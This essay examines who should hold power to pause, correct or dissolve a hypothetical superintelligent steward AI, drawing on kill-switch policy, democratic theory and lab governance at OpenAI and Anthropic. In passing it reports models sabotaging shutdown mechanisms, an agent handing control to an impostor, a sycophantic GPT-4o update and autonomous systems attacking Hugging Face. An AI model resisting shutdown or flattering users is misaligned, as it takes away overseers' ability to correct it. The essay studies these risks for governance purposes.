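# Who should hold authority to correct or dissolve a superintelligent steward

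## What it means to correct, pause or dissolve a superintelligent steward

A superintelligent steward is an imagined artificial intelligence, far more capable than people, that humanity has entrusted with protecting and administering civilization. It might run power grids and water supplies, watch for pandemics and settle disputes between states. Such a steward could go wrong, and people would then want an *override*, meaning any human power to pause, correct or dissolve it. The candidates to hold this power include the laboratory that built the steward, a single government, a group of states and an assembly of citizens chosen by lot.

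Early sketches of a steward already included an override. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described a superintelligence that would act on what humankind would want under better conditions, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". If those wishes proved too contradictory or unpredictable to work out, a system still early in its development would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or begin a controlled shutdown rather than guess. Another idea, which *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI* criticizes, gives an off switch to an "Extrapolated Person", roughly an idealized version of somebody, computed by a machine. Both designs depend heavily on one person or one small team.

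Researchers call the property of accepting correction and shutdown *corrigibility*. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats it as both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical, since a corrigible superintelligence accepts limits that it could overcome. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Who should hold an override matters only if engineers solve this problem well enough, so what follows assumes that people do keep some override.

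There is good reason to want a working override even if the steward behaves well, because it does much to keep delegation from becoming permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of humanity's meaningful influence over its long-term course, along with any realistic way to regain it. People could stay alive and prosperous throughout. The paper does not count delegation alone as permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

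### Three kinds of override

A *pause* is a temporary halt that people can undo. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a close parallel, and the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, calls it a pure example of an emergency halt. The US aviation regulator barred the aircraft on 13 March 2019, days after a second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The regulator set no end date for the ban, and lifted it in November 2020 after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed before flying again.

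*Correcting* the steward means changing its goals, rules or powers while it stays in office. For example, when the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road.

To *dissolve* the steward is to end its mandate permanently. The closest equivalent in current AI law is an order to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission told the photo company Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had developed with biometric data from users' photographs. Perez points out that such orders are weak because the company certifies its own compliance in a sworn statement, and an outsider cannot readily confirm that no copy survives. People who dissolved a steward would have the same trouble confirming that no copy of it remained.

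Pausing a steward is in principle the least disruptive of the three measures and the easiest to reverse, and dissolving it is the most disruptive and the hardest to reverse. But lifting a pause does not restore what people lost during it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling firms later went bankrupt. Correction can also be reversed in principle, but it is the most attractive of the three to anyone who wants power, because a wrongful correction leaves the steward running and in effect gives control of it to whoever rewrote its goals.

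### Who can stop it and who may order it

Technical capacity is the ability to stop a system, and legal authority is the right to order it stopped. Different people often hold the two, and either can be missing. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires makers of high-risk systems to build in a stop function for the human overseer, but Perez finds that no public authority has the power to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let a cabinet secretary order such a stop.

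Perez used about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, to find out whether the legal authority or the technical means to stop an AI system is more often missing. Two language models from rival laboratories classified each case independently, and he kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80 percent. In 632 of those 972, a stop had been possible but either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technical means (126 cases) did not exist. The method explains some of this pattern, because a catalogue of harms will contain few successful stops and Perez's coding rules counted harms such as deepfakes as legal gaps.

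The balance reverses for *agentic* systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Among these, Perez counted 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. Thirty-five cases, most of them vehicles and robots, are thin evidence about a superintelligent steward. Still, a steward would be an extreme agentic system, and the pattern makes sense. The more a machine acts on its own, the less it helps to authorize someone to stop it unless that person also has a working switch. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some current models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In a separate benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown at a rate of only about 16 percent. Perez concludes that stopping an agent must depend on controls it can't reach.

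He then poses three questions for any law of stopping: how authority should be distributed across the places where a system can be halted, whose knowledge should count in deciding to halt it, and what safeguards should exist in case the stop fails. The second seems especially hard to answer for a steward, since much of the evidence about its conduct would come through the steward itself.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which people can shut off a present-day AI, from chips and data centers up to the software and the network connections through which the system acts. Each level has its own "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and need not be the developer. At each level, stops can be narrow or broad. An operator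 can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and block one internet address or many. Broad stops do more collateral damage. Shutting off an agent that has escaped its test environment may require several broad stops at once, with several owners acting together.

Stopping an AI can be very easy if a company controls the servers. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation says in Hall (2026), *What even is an AI kill switch?*. But he calls stopping one on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

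A steward would also be harder to stop than a misbehaving agent because people would depend on it. Perez sketches a scenario in which an AI that allocates a country's energy diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants. Even after the AI is halted, capacity takes days to return, and the population has no fallback in the meantime. The scenario is plausible, since a bloom of bacteria knocked out most of Israel's desalination in September 2026.

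The July 2013 rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows how a halt can remove what was keeping people safe. Firefighters put out a fire in the lead locomotive of a parked oil train and shut down its engine, following railway instructions. That engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train alone, so it rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people.

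Perez's remedy is to legally require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service through any AI interruption. But the capacity to do so tends to decline when nobody needs it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes how a superintelligent tier of government would gradually displace the human tier through routine work, as its results became plainly better on more and more problems. Pausing a steward that had done its job well for thirty years might therefore do far more harm than pausing one in its first year.

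### Two errors and the threshold between them

An override can fail when it is needed or succeed when it is wrongful. Perez shows that even the red stop button beside an escalator has both problems. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button next to him, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once chosen not to publicize its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

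Making a stop easier to use reduces failures to stop when necessary but invites unnecessary stops. Boston ran a campaign telling riders to press the stop button, and when the same escalator trapped another person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. But one British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in one year. AI agents can also be too easy to stop. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

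When several people share an override, the rule for counting their consent sets the balance between the two errors. Each person or body whose consent counts is a *key holder*. Under a *k-of-n threshold*, any *k* of the *n* key holders can carry out the override together, but fewer cannot. Designers can enforce this rule by counting votes or splitting a cryptographic key. The *blocking group*, the smallest group whose refusal stops the override, has *n* − *k* + 1 members. If an override needs 7 of 10 holders, any 4 can block it, because their refusal leaves only 6.

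Some invented numbers make the trade-off visible. Let each of ten holders judge independently and be right eight times in ten, so that each consents to a needed override with probability 0.8 and to a wrongful one with probability 0.2. The binomial formula then gives these chances:

| Threshold | Blocking group | Needed override fails | Wrongful override succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 8 | 0.008% | 32% |
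| 5 of 10 | 6 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 12% | 0.09% |
| 9 of 10 | 2 | 62% | 0.0004% |

No threshold minimizes both failed and wrongful overrides, but better judgment by the holders makes both rarer. If each holder is right nine times in ten, a needed override under the 7-of-10 rule fails about 1.3 percent of the time instead of 12 percent. Access to evidence therefore matters as much as the counting rule.

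The weak point is the assumption that key holders decide independently. Real key holders read the same reports and belong to the same alliances, and an interested party can pressure several of them at once. Suppose an outsider who wants no override has *captured* two of the ten holders, meaning that these two now decide as the outsider wishes. The 7-of-10 rule then requires seven of the eight honest holders to agree, and a needed override fails about half the time, even though the outsider is two holders short of the four needed to guarantee a block.

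Designers can also make shutdown the default. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI suggests in Hall's article that every data-center chip could depend on a keep-alive message, arriving perhaps once a minute, and that the system would not operate without it. If 7 of 10 holders had to sign that message, any 4 could stop the steward by withholding their signatures, whereas under the ordinary rule they could only block an override. This would suit people who fear a runaway steward above all, but it would be alarming in a country whose water supply depended on the signatures arriving.

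### Four tests for a key holder

*Legitimacy* is the right to decide for others, not just the ability to do so. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, the way officials and companies now decide access to the most advanced AI has weak legitimacy because it leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little agency.

*Speed* is whether the holders can act before the harm is done. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act gives companies up to fifteen days to report some serious incidents, which would be far too slow for a failure that spreads in an hour.

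*Resistance to capture* is how hard it is for an outsider to gain control of enough key holders to force or block an override. If four holders in a 7-of-10 scheme owe money to the same state, that state has a veto, even if the founding document does not grant it one.

*Fairness to nations without a key* is how the arrangement treats countries that live under the steward but have no part in the override. In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reported that the order covered even people at allied institutions. Washington later reversed the order, and the people it shut out had lost only the use of a product. If the steward were paused, a country without a key could lose its electricity or water through a decision it could not prevent.

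## Who is entitled to a say: the affected and the subjected

If people outside a country pause the steward and the country loses its electricity, they have harmed the country. Whether they have also wronged it depends on who had a right to take part in the decision. Political philosophers call the question of who has that right the *boundary problem*. Democracy is rule by the people, so someone must decide who the people are, but a vote cannot decide this without a prior ruling on who may vote. Arrhenius remarks in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that classical writers on democracy gave the problem surprisingly little attention.

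Two answers dominate the modern literature. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects has a right to a say in it. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Under the *all-subjected principle*, the right belongs to everyone whom the decision binds or coerces. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, finds this principle in the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they could sit in the legislature. A fishing quota, for example, binds only the fishermen of the country that passes it, but it can affect foreign fishermen too.

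To compare the principles, suppose a steward manages the power grids of 60 countries (the managed countries) and advises the governments of 80 more (the advised countries), while the remaining 53 of the United Nations' 193 members ban it (the banning countries).

### Why "affected" tends to mean everyone

The political theorist Robert Goodin has pushed the all-affected principle furthest. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), he argues that the usual practice of drawing electorates by territory or nationality makes sense only because neighbors and compatriots tend to have interlinked interests. He reasons that if those interests are what matter, they should define the electorate directly.

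Goodin argues that it is incoherent to enfranchise the people a decision actually affects, because who they are depends on the result of the vote, so nobody can identify them beforehand. For example, if a vote to pause the steward passes, the managed countries suffer blackouts, while the banning countries may notice little. But if the vote fails and the steward turns out to be dangerous, the banning countries may suffer as badly as anyone.

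Goodin includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. But someone also has to decide which options go on the agenda, and almost any option could. As Lagerspetz explains, a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could always have been spent on another, so nearly everybody has a potential interest in nearly every decision. Taken seriously, the principle would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Goodin accepts this as the ideal but concedes that it is impracticable. As a second best, he suggests international law under which outsiders could claim compensation. Under such a law, whoever ordered the steward to pause might have to compensate outsiders for any blackouts that followed.

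Lagerspetz thinks the principle is no longer useful in Goodin's version. People turned to it for help in drawing boundaries, and the ideal electorate now has none. The principle also doesn't identify a second-best electorate. If a worldwide vote on a pause is too slow, it does not follow that the 140 countries using the steward should vote instead, because their vote may be too slow as well.

Lagerspetz also objects to giving too many people a vote. Goodin had argued that this does no harm, since people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters have prejudices and meddlesome preferences. Suppose a decision matters to a thousand people, and a million others vote on it too. If the million split 50.1 to 49.9, their margin is 2,000 votes, enough to defeat the thousand even when they are unanimous. Voters in the banning countries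 could likewise dissolve the steward out of distrust, though they would not be the ones sitting in the dark. This objection loses force as the steward becomes more dangerous, because everybody has a real stake in a superintelligence that might escape control.

### Effects without a right to a say

Robert Nozick attacked the all-affected principle more fundamentally in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her choice deeply affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Musicians whose jobs depend on a famous conductor get no vote on his retirement. Nozick's closest example to the steward is a bus that its owner lends out for a year. The borrowers build their lives around it, and when the owner returns, they claim a say in whether he can have it back. Nozick rejects this claim. In each case somebody already has the right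 to decide, and the effects on other people do not remove that right.

A laboratory that had built the steward could use Nozick's bus argument to defend switching it off at will. Defenders of the all-affected principle can easily answer the marriage case by exempting private choices, as Goodin does in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, which holds that even a democratic majority may not intrude on a private sphere. The bus case needs a different answer. The borrowers knew when they would have to return the bus and could find another, but countries that had let their human grid operators go might find no replacement for the steward. Nozick also assumes an owner with a settled right to decide, whereas the question here is whether anybody has such a right over a steward.

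Still, his examples make it hard to believe that being greatly affected is enough by itself to entitle someone to a say. People who depend on the steward need a further reason, and the most promising one is that the steward rules them.

### Coercion at the border

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, bases the right to a say on coercion. He argues that a state owes a democratic justification to everyone it coerces, and that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, through fences, detention and deportation. The state therefore owes foreigners a justification too, in institutions where they can take part. Citizens may still control the border alone, but only if a process that includes foreigners delegates that control to them.

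Abizadeh rejects the objection that a democracy answers to its own people and foreigners do not belong to it. He thinks this assumes what it needs to prove, because no vote of the people could have settled who the people were in the first place, and drawing the line itself exercises power over those left outside. He concludes that the *demos*, the people entitled to rule themselves, has no boundary in principle. The same reasoning bears on any list of key holders for a steward that can give enforceable orders. The states that wrote the list could not cite it as proof that everyone else had no standing.

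Abizadeh holds that people can be subject to coercion even if it doesn't change their behavior. A Zambian who never wanted to enter the United States is still subject to its border laws, just as a peaceful person is subject to the law against murder. By this test, a household that willingly follows the steward's rationing order is subject to coercion if the police would enforce the order. Disconnecting a household is a harder case, because Abizadeh treats physical force against a person as sufficient for coercion but leaves open whether other ways of removing people's options count. A steward might govern mostly in those other ways.

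The philosopher David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) by distinguishing coercion from prevention. He argues that preventing somebody from doing one thing need not undermine their autonomy and so gives them no democratic rights. A pause looks like prevention, because it cuts people off from a service without ordering them to do anything. But it could still harm those who depend on the service, such as patients in a hospital with no backup power. In his rejoinder, *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), Abizadeh traces the dispute to different assumptions about coercion, autonomy and democratic legitimacy.

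Another critic, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, would limit the right to people whom a state coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. That would exclude most foreigners at a border but not the residents of a managed country, because most of them cannot leave and they live under the steward for as long as its mandate lasts.

### The case for bounded peoples

In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller argues that both principles leave too much out. He separates the *constituency* (who may take part) from the *domain* (where and to whom the decisions apply) and the *scope* (which issues the body may decide). In his view, the all-affected principle fails to explain why having an interest in a decision gives anyone a right to help make it. The all-subjected principle does better on that point, but it assumes the domain and scope are already settled. Miller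 would choose units that promote political equality and solidarity among their members, which often means keeping existing states. His earlier *Democracy's Domain* (2009) also defended bounded peoples, arguing that democracy works best among people who trust and identify with one another.

Goodin argues that territory is no longer a good guide, though he agrees it was when people mostly dealt with those who lived nearby. States' policies now affect distant foreigners in many ways, and states have extended their criminal law abroad, to foreign counterfeiters and people who plan terrorism anywhere. So both principles now require larger electorates. Goodin would leave local matters to local voters and add a higher tier of government, with limited powers, in which everyone affected or subjected across borders has a vote.

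This doesn't answer Miller's worry about trust. A worldwide electorate that had never decided anything together would be bad at judging whether a superintelligence was deceiving it. Miller's point about scope also helps in designing an override, because a council that can only pause the steward needs less trust from outsiders than one that can also rewrite its goals.

### Who votes on the steward

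The table applies each view to the 193 countries.

| View | Vote on a pause | Vote on dissolution |
|---|---|---|
| All actually affected | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |
| All possibly affected | All 193 countries | All 193 countries |
| All subjected | The 60 managed countries | The 60, or all 193 if a worldwide ban on rebuilding follows |
| Bounded peoples | Each managed country, for its own grid | Each managed country, for its own grid |
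| Nozick | Whoever already holds the right | Whoever already holds the right |

The all-subjected principle covers only the managed countries because those are the only places where the steward gives orders that people must obey. In an advised country, the government turns the advice into law and is accountable for it, though this distinction would be less clear if the government adopted whatever the steward recommended. Dissolving the steward could extend the principle to everyone. To make the dissolution last, the key holders might have to ban anyone from rebuilding the steward, and enforcing that ban in every country would subject everyone to coercion. A pause of a few weeks would rarely need such a ban.

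Each people can decide for itself only if engineers can disconnect the steward from one country at a time. If the steward is a single system that stops everywhere at once, a country that pauses it also pauses it for the other 59, so the governments will have to negotiate.

### Weighting votes by what people stand to lose

Giving everybody a vote seems less odd if people with more at stake get more votes. Abizadeh suggests something similar for borders, with the weakest participation rights for foreigners to whom entry has little value, stronger rights for those who need it to have a decent range of options, and perhaps the strongest for citizens. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare several ways to weight votes. Under one, a person's weight on each decision is proportional to how much that decision affects them relative to others. Under another, which they credit to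 Goodin and Tanasoca, everyone gets the same total voting power and can spread it across decisions as they like.

Some invented numbers show how much the weights can matter. Assume that all 193 countries have equal populations. In a vote on a pause, let each resident of a managed country have a stake of 10, each resident of an advised country a stake of 2, and each resident of a banning country a stake of 1. For dissolution, which lasts, raise the last two to 5 and 4. The rounded shares of the vote are then:

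| Countries | One vote each | Weighted, pause | Weighted, dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 managed | 31% | 74% | 50% |
| 80 advised | 41% | 20% | 33% |
| 53 banning | 27% | 7% | 17% |

The managed countries would be a minority under equal voting, on a question that could leave them without power. These weights give them control over the decision to pause and leave them just short of a majority on dissolution. That seems about right, though dissolution would also affect people not yet born, who cannot vote.

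Goodin prefers one vote per person for his higher tier of government. He argues that a legislature deals with many subjects, so a voter with little at stake in one will have a lot at stake in another, and the differences balance out over time. He admits that this argument fails for special-purpose bodies such as a water board. A council whose only job is to pause, correct or dissolve a steward is much more like a water board than a legislature, so his defense of equal votes does not cover it. Giving people equal voting power across a series of decisions does not help much either, since there may be only one decision that matters.

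Somebody has to measure the stakes before votes can be weighted by them. Goodin warns that people who report their own stakes will exaggerate to gain votes. If everyone in the banning countries claimed a stake of 10 in a pause, their share of the vote would rise from 7 to 41 percent, and the managed countries would lose their majority. An independent assessor would not solve the problem. *The boundaries of transnational democracy* (2011) points out that any account of who is affected rests on a disputable theory of people's interests, and the steward would probably have the best data on who needs the grid. The International Monetary Fund and the EU Council weight votes by simpler measures that outsiders can check, but these only approximate what people stand to lose.

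### Legitimacy without a world electorate

If a worldwide vote is impracticable, an override council might still be legitimate on other grounds. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council have a right to rule. They do not think the consent of states is enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to confer, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy that joins because staying out would hurt it badly has not joined voluntarily, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. Likewise, a country that could not run its power grid without the steward could not freely refuse when the council asked it to renew its consent.

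Buchanan and Keohane also reject global democracy as a requirement, because there is no worldwide public that regularly debates its common affairs and no structure through which it could govern. Their alternative, the Complex Standard, has several parts:

- Democracies that respect rights should continue to consent to the institution.
- It should not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights.
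- It should provide benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and no feasible alternative should do significantly better.
- Its conduct should match its own rules and goals. The International Monetary Fund failed here in the 1990s, when it relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons.
- Outsiders should be able to get the information they need to judge all this, and to challenge the institution's goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

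The last part matters because insiders know far more than anyone else. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. Outsiders can reasonably assume the worst. Buchanan and Keohane do not require everyone affected to take part in this scrutiny, at least for now.

The standard suits an override council better than it suits the steward. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that depend on states' consent and do only part of a government's work. A steward that runs 60 power grids is closer to a government. A council could meet most of the standard by publishing its evidence and explaining every pause it ordered or refused. It might have to keep its plans secret from the steward before acting, but that does not justify keeping them secret afterwards.

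Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply a more demanding test to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum and find that much of today's global AI governance lacks properties it would need to be legitimate. They also argue that handing certain decisions to AI systems would itself reduce legitimacy. If they are right, the steward would not gain a right to rule by supplying reliable electricity for thirty years.

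### A vote, a veto, a representative or a hearing

People who agree on who deserves a say may still disagree about what having a say requires. Abizadeh leaves open whether people must vote in person or can act through representatives. He requires that they be able to see themselves as free and equal authors of the laws they live under, which rules out a permanent majority imposing its will on a permanent minority. An assembly in which 133 other countries could always outvote the 60 managed ones would probably fail this test.

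A veto would protect the managed countries, but it would also make the steward much harder to stop. If each of the 60 could veto a pause, a steward that wanted to keep running would need to win over only one government. A veto over dissolution is easier to defend, because a pause could contain the danger while governments argued. Even then, one captured government could prolong the steward's mandate indefinitely.

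A say can also be weaker than a vote. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, begin with a novel in which a billionaire tries to fix the climate single-handedly by firing projectiles from Texas. They hold that the people affected by such a decision should be able to influence it, though not necessarily by voting. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that countries became democratic gradually. Limits on the ruler's arbitrary power and ways of holding the ruler to account came early, and a mass electorate came late.

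One such limit is a right to a hearing. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedures of domestic administrative law, under which an agency publishes a proposed rule and takes objections before adopting it. An emergency pause would leave no time for this, so the council would have to hear objections within days of pausing the steward and then decide whether to continue the pause. There would usually be time for a hearing before dissolution, especially if the steward were already paused. Even with a hearing, a country whose water pumps ran on the steward's grid could lose its water if the council rejected its objections.

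## The laboratory that built it

The laboratory that built the steward would start with more advantages than any other candidate. Its engineers would already be on duty with working controls, and they would know the system better than anyone else. They could act within minutes, whereas an override council would take time to assemble.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American labs, both acknowledge that outsiders lag far behind them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company retrained its gpt-oss models for harm to test what someone else could do with them. It asked outside experts to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments, because few organizations beyond the big labs had the infrastructure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a gap between what evaluators understand about the company's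 systems and what the company itself understands.

But the builder may not know enough either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it too.

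The builder's speed also depends on someone deciding to act. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Some testers had said beforehand that the model seemed slightly off, but other results looked good and the company went ahead. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

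### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was a business controlled by a nonprofit board. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Its six members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had almost no warning. Over the weekend investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. It refused, and late on Sunday it chose Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

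Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

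Nobody had legally overruled the directors, but they lacked the power to make their decision last. They could have kept Altman out and let the staff leave, but the research would then have continued at Microsoft, which already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Any three of the six directors could have blocked the dismissal. The employees had no votes but could still undo it, because the company was worth little without them.

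The case is an imperfect guide to correcting or dissolving a steward. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Engineers might accept an order to pause a machine they feared more readily than they accepted the loss of a popular boss. But many of OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. People who owned shares in a profitable steward would have a similar financial reason to resist a pause.

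### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation therefore kept formal control, but through the corporation's board, and at the outset nearly all of the foundation's directors sat on both boards.

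The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured some conditions. The corporation's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards, including halting a model's release.

This is an improvement on 2023, when the board's main power was to fire people. But the committee would still need employees to carry out a halt, and its parent foundation would probably lose money, since the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. The explicit power to halt also concerns releases, and a steward that had run power grids for years would have been released long before.

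### Anthropic's trust after the public offering

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, gave a similar power to people with no financial stake in the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before its public offering, states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board through a single special share. This share never expires, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). In October the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty.

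*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board before the offering. The trust had four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant, so its directors were only half of the six in office instead of a majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided if the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a model and the other three had disagreed.

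The offering in November 2026 left the trust in place and gave the seven co-founders one jointly held share. That share has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose, and public shareholders have the other 49.9 percent. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share's votes follow the same split as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.

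The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic has written something like the outcome of OpenAI's crisis into its rules, because leaders backed by staff can defeat the body meant to check them. Investors and governments can at least see this in advance.

People elsewhere have little say in the arrangement. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must consider the interests of those its conduct materially affects, a duty that resembles the all-affected principle. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it. The trustees choose their own successors, and people in a country whose power grid the steward ran could not vote for any of them.

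### Whose oversight Claude should accept

A lab also shapes what its model learns about who may stop it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human efforts to oversee, correct or shut down AI. Claude may object and may decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage or try to escape. If the people Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

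Anthropic bases its authority over Claude on current laws and norms, which it argues make it responsible for training and overseeing the model, rather than on any special wisdom of its own. It also argues that a model choosing a different overseer for itself would already be going rogue. This resembles Nozick's view that a decision belongs to whoever already has the right to make it. The rule is reasonable for a product that existing law covers, but it gives a lab a much weaker claim over a superintelligent steward, because no settled law or norm determines who should oversee one.

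The constitution also covers cases where someone bypasses Anthropic's processes, for example by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or training it without authorization. If Claude has strong evidence of this, it should withdraw its help and become passive. It should still not deceive anyone, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes.

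Passivity is a mild outcome for a chatbot, but a steward that became passive would in effect have paused itself, and the 60 countries it manages in the earlier example could lose their electricity without a vote. A saboteur could cause this just by faking evidence that somebody had bypassed the lab's processes.

### Evaluators inside the labs

If the public cannot rely on a lab to check itself, outsiders can at least monitor it from inside. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Altman made a similar promise after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

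Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, is the more generous. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions.

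OpenAI announced pilots with four organizations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

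The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are even more restrictive. The nonprofit will have six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves its staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI declined, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because a lab could misuse its most capable system without ever releasing it. Of the other two organizations, METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers.

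Even these terms are looser than those in contract excerpts OpenAI published a year earlier, which required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing.

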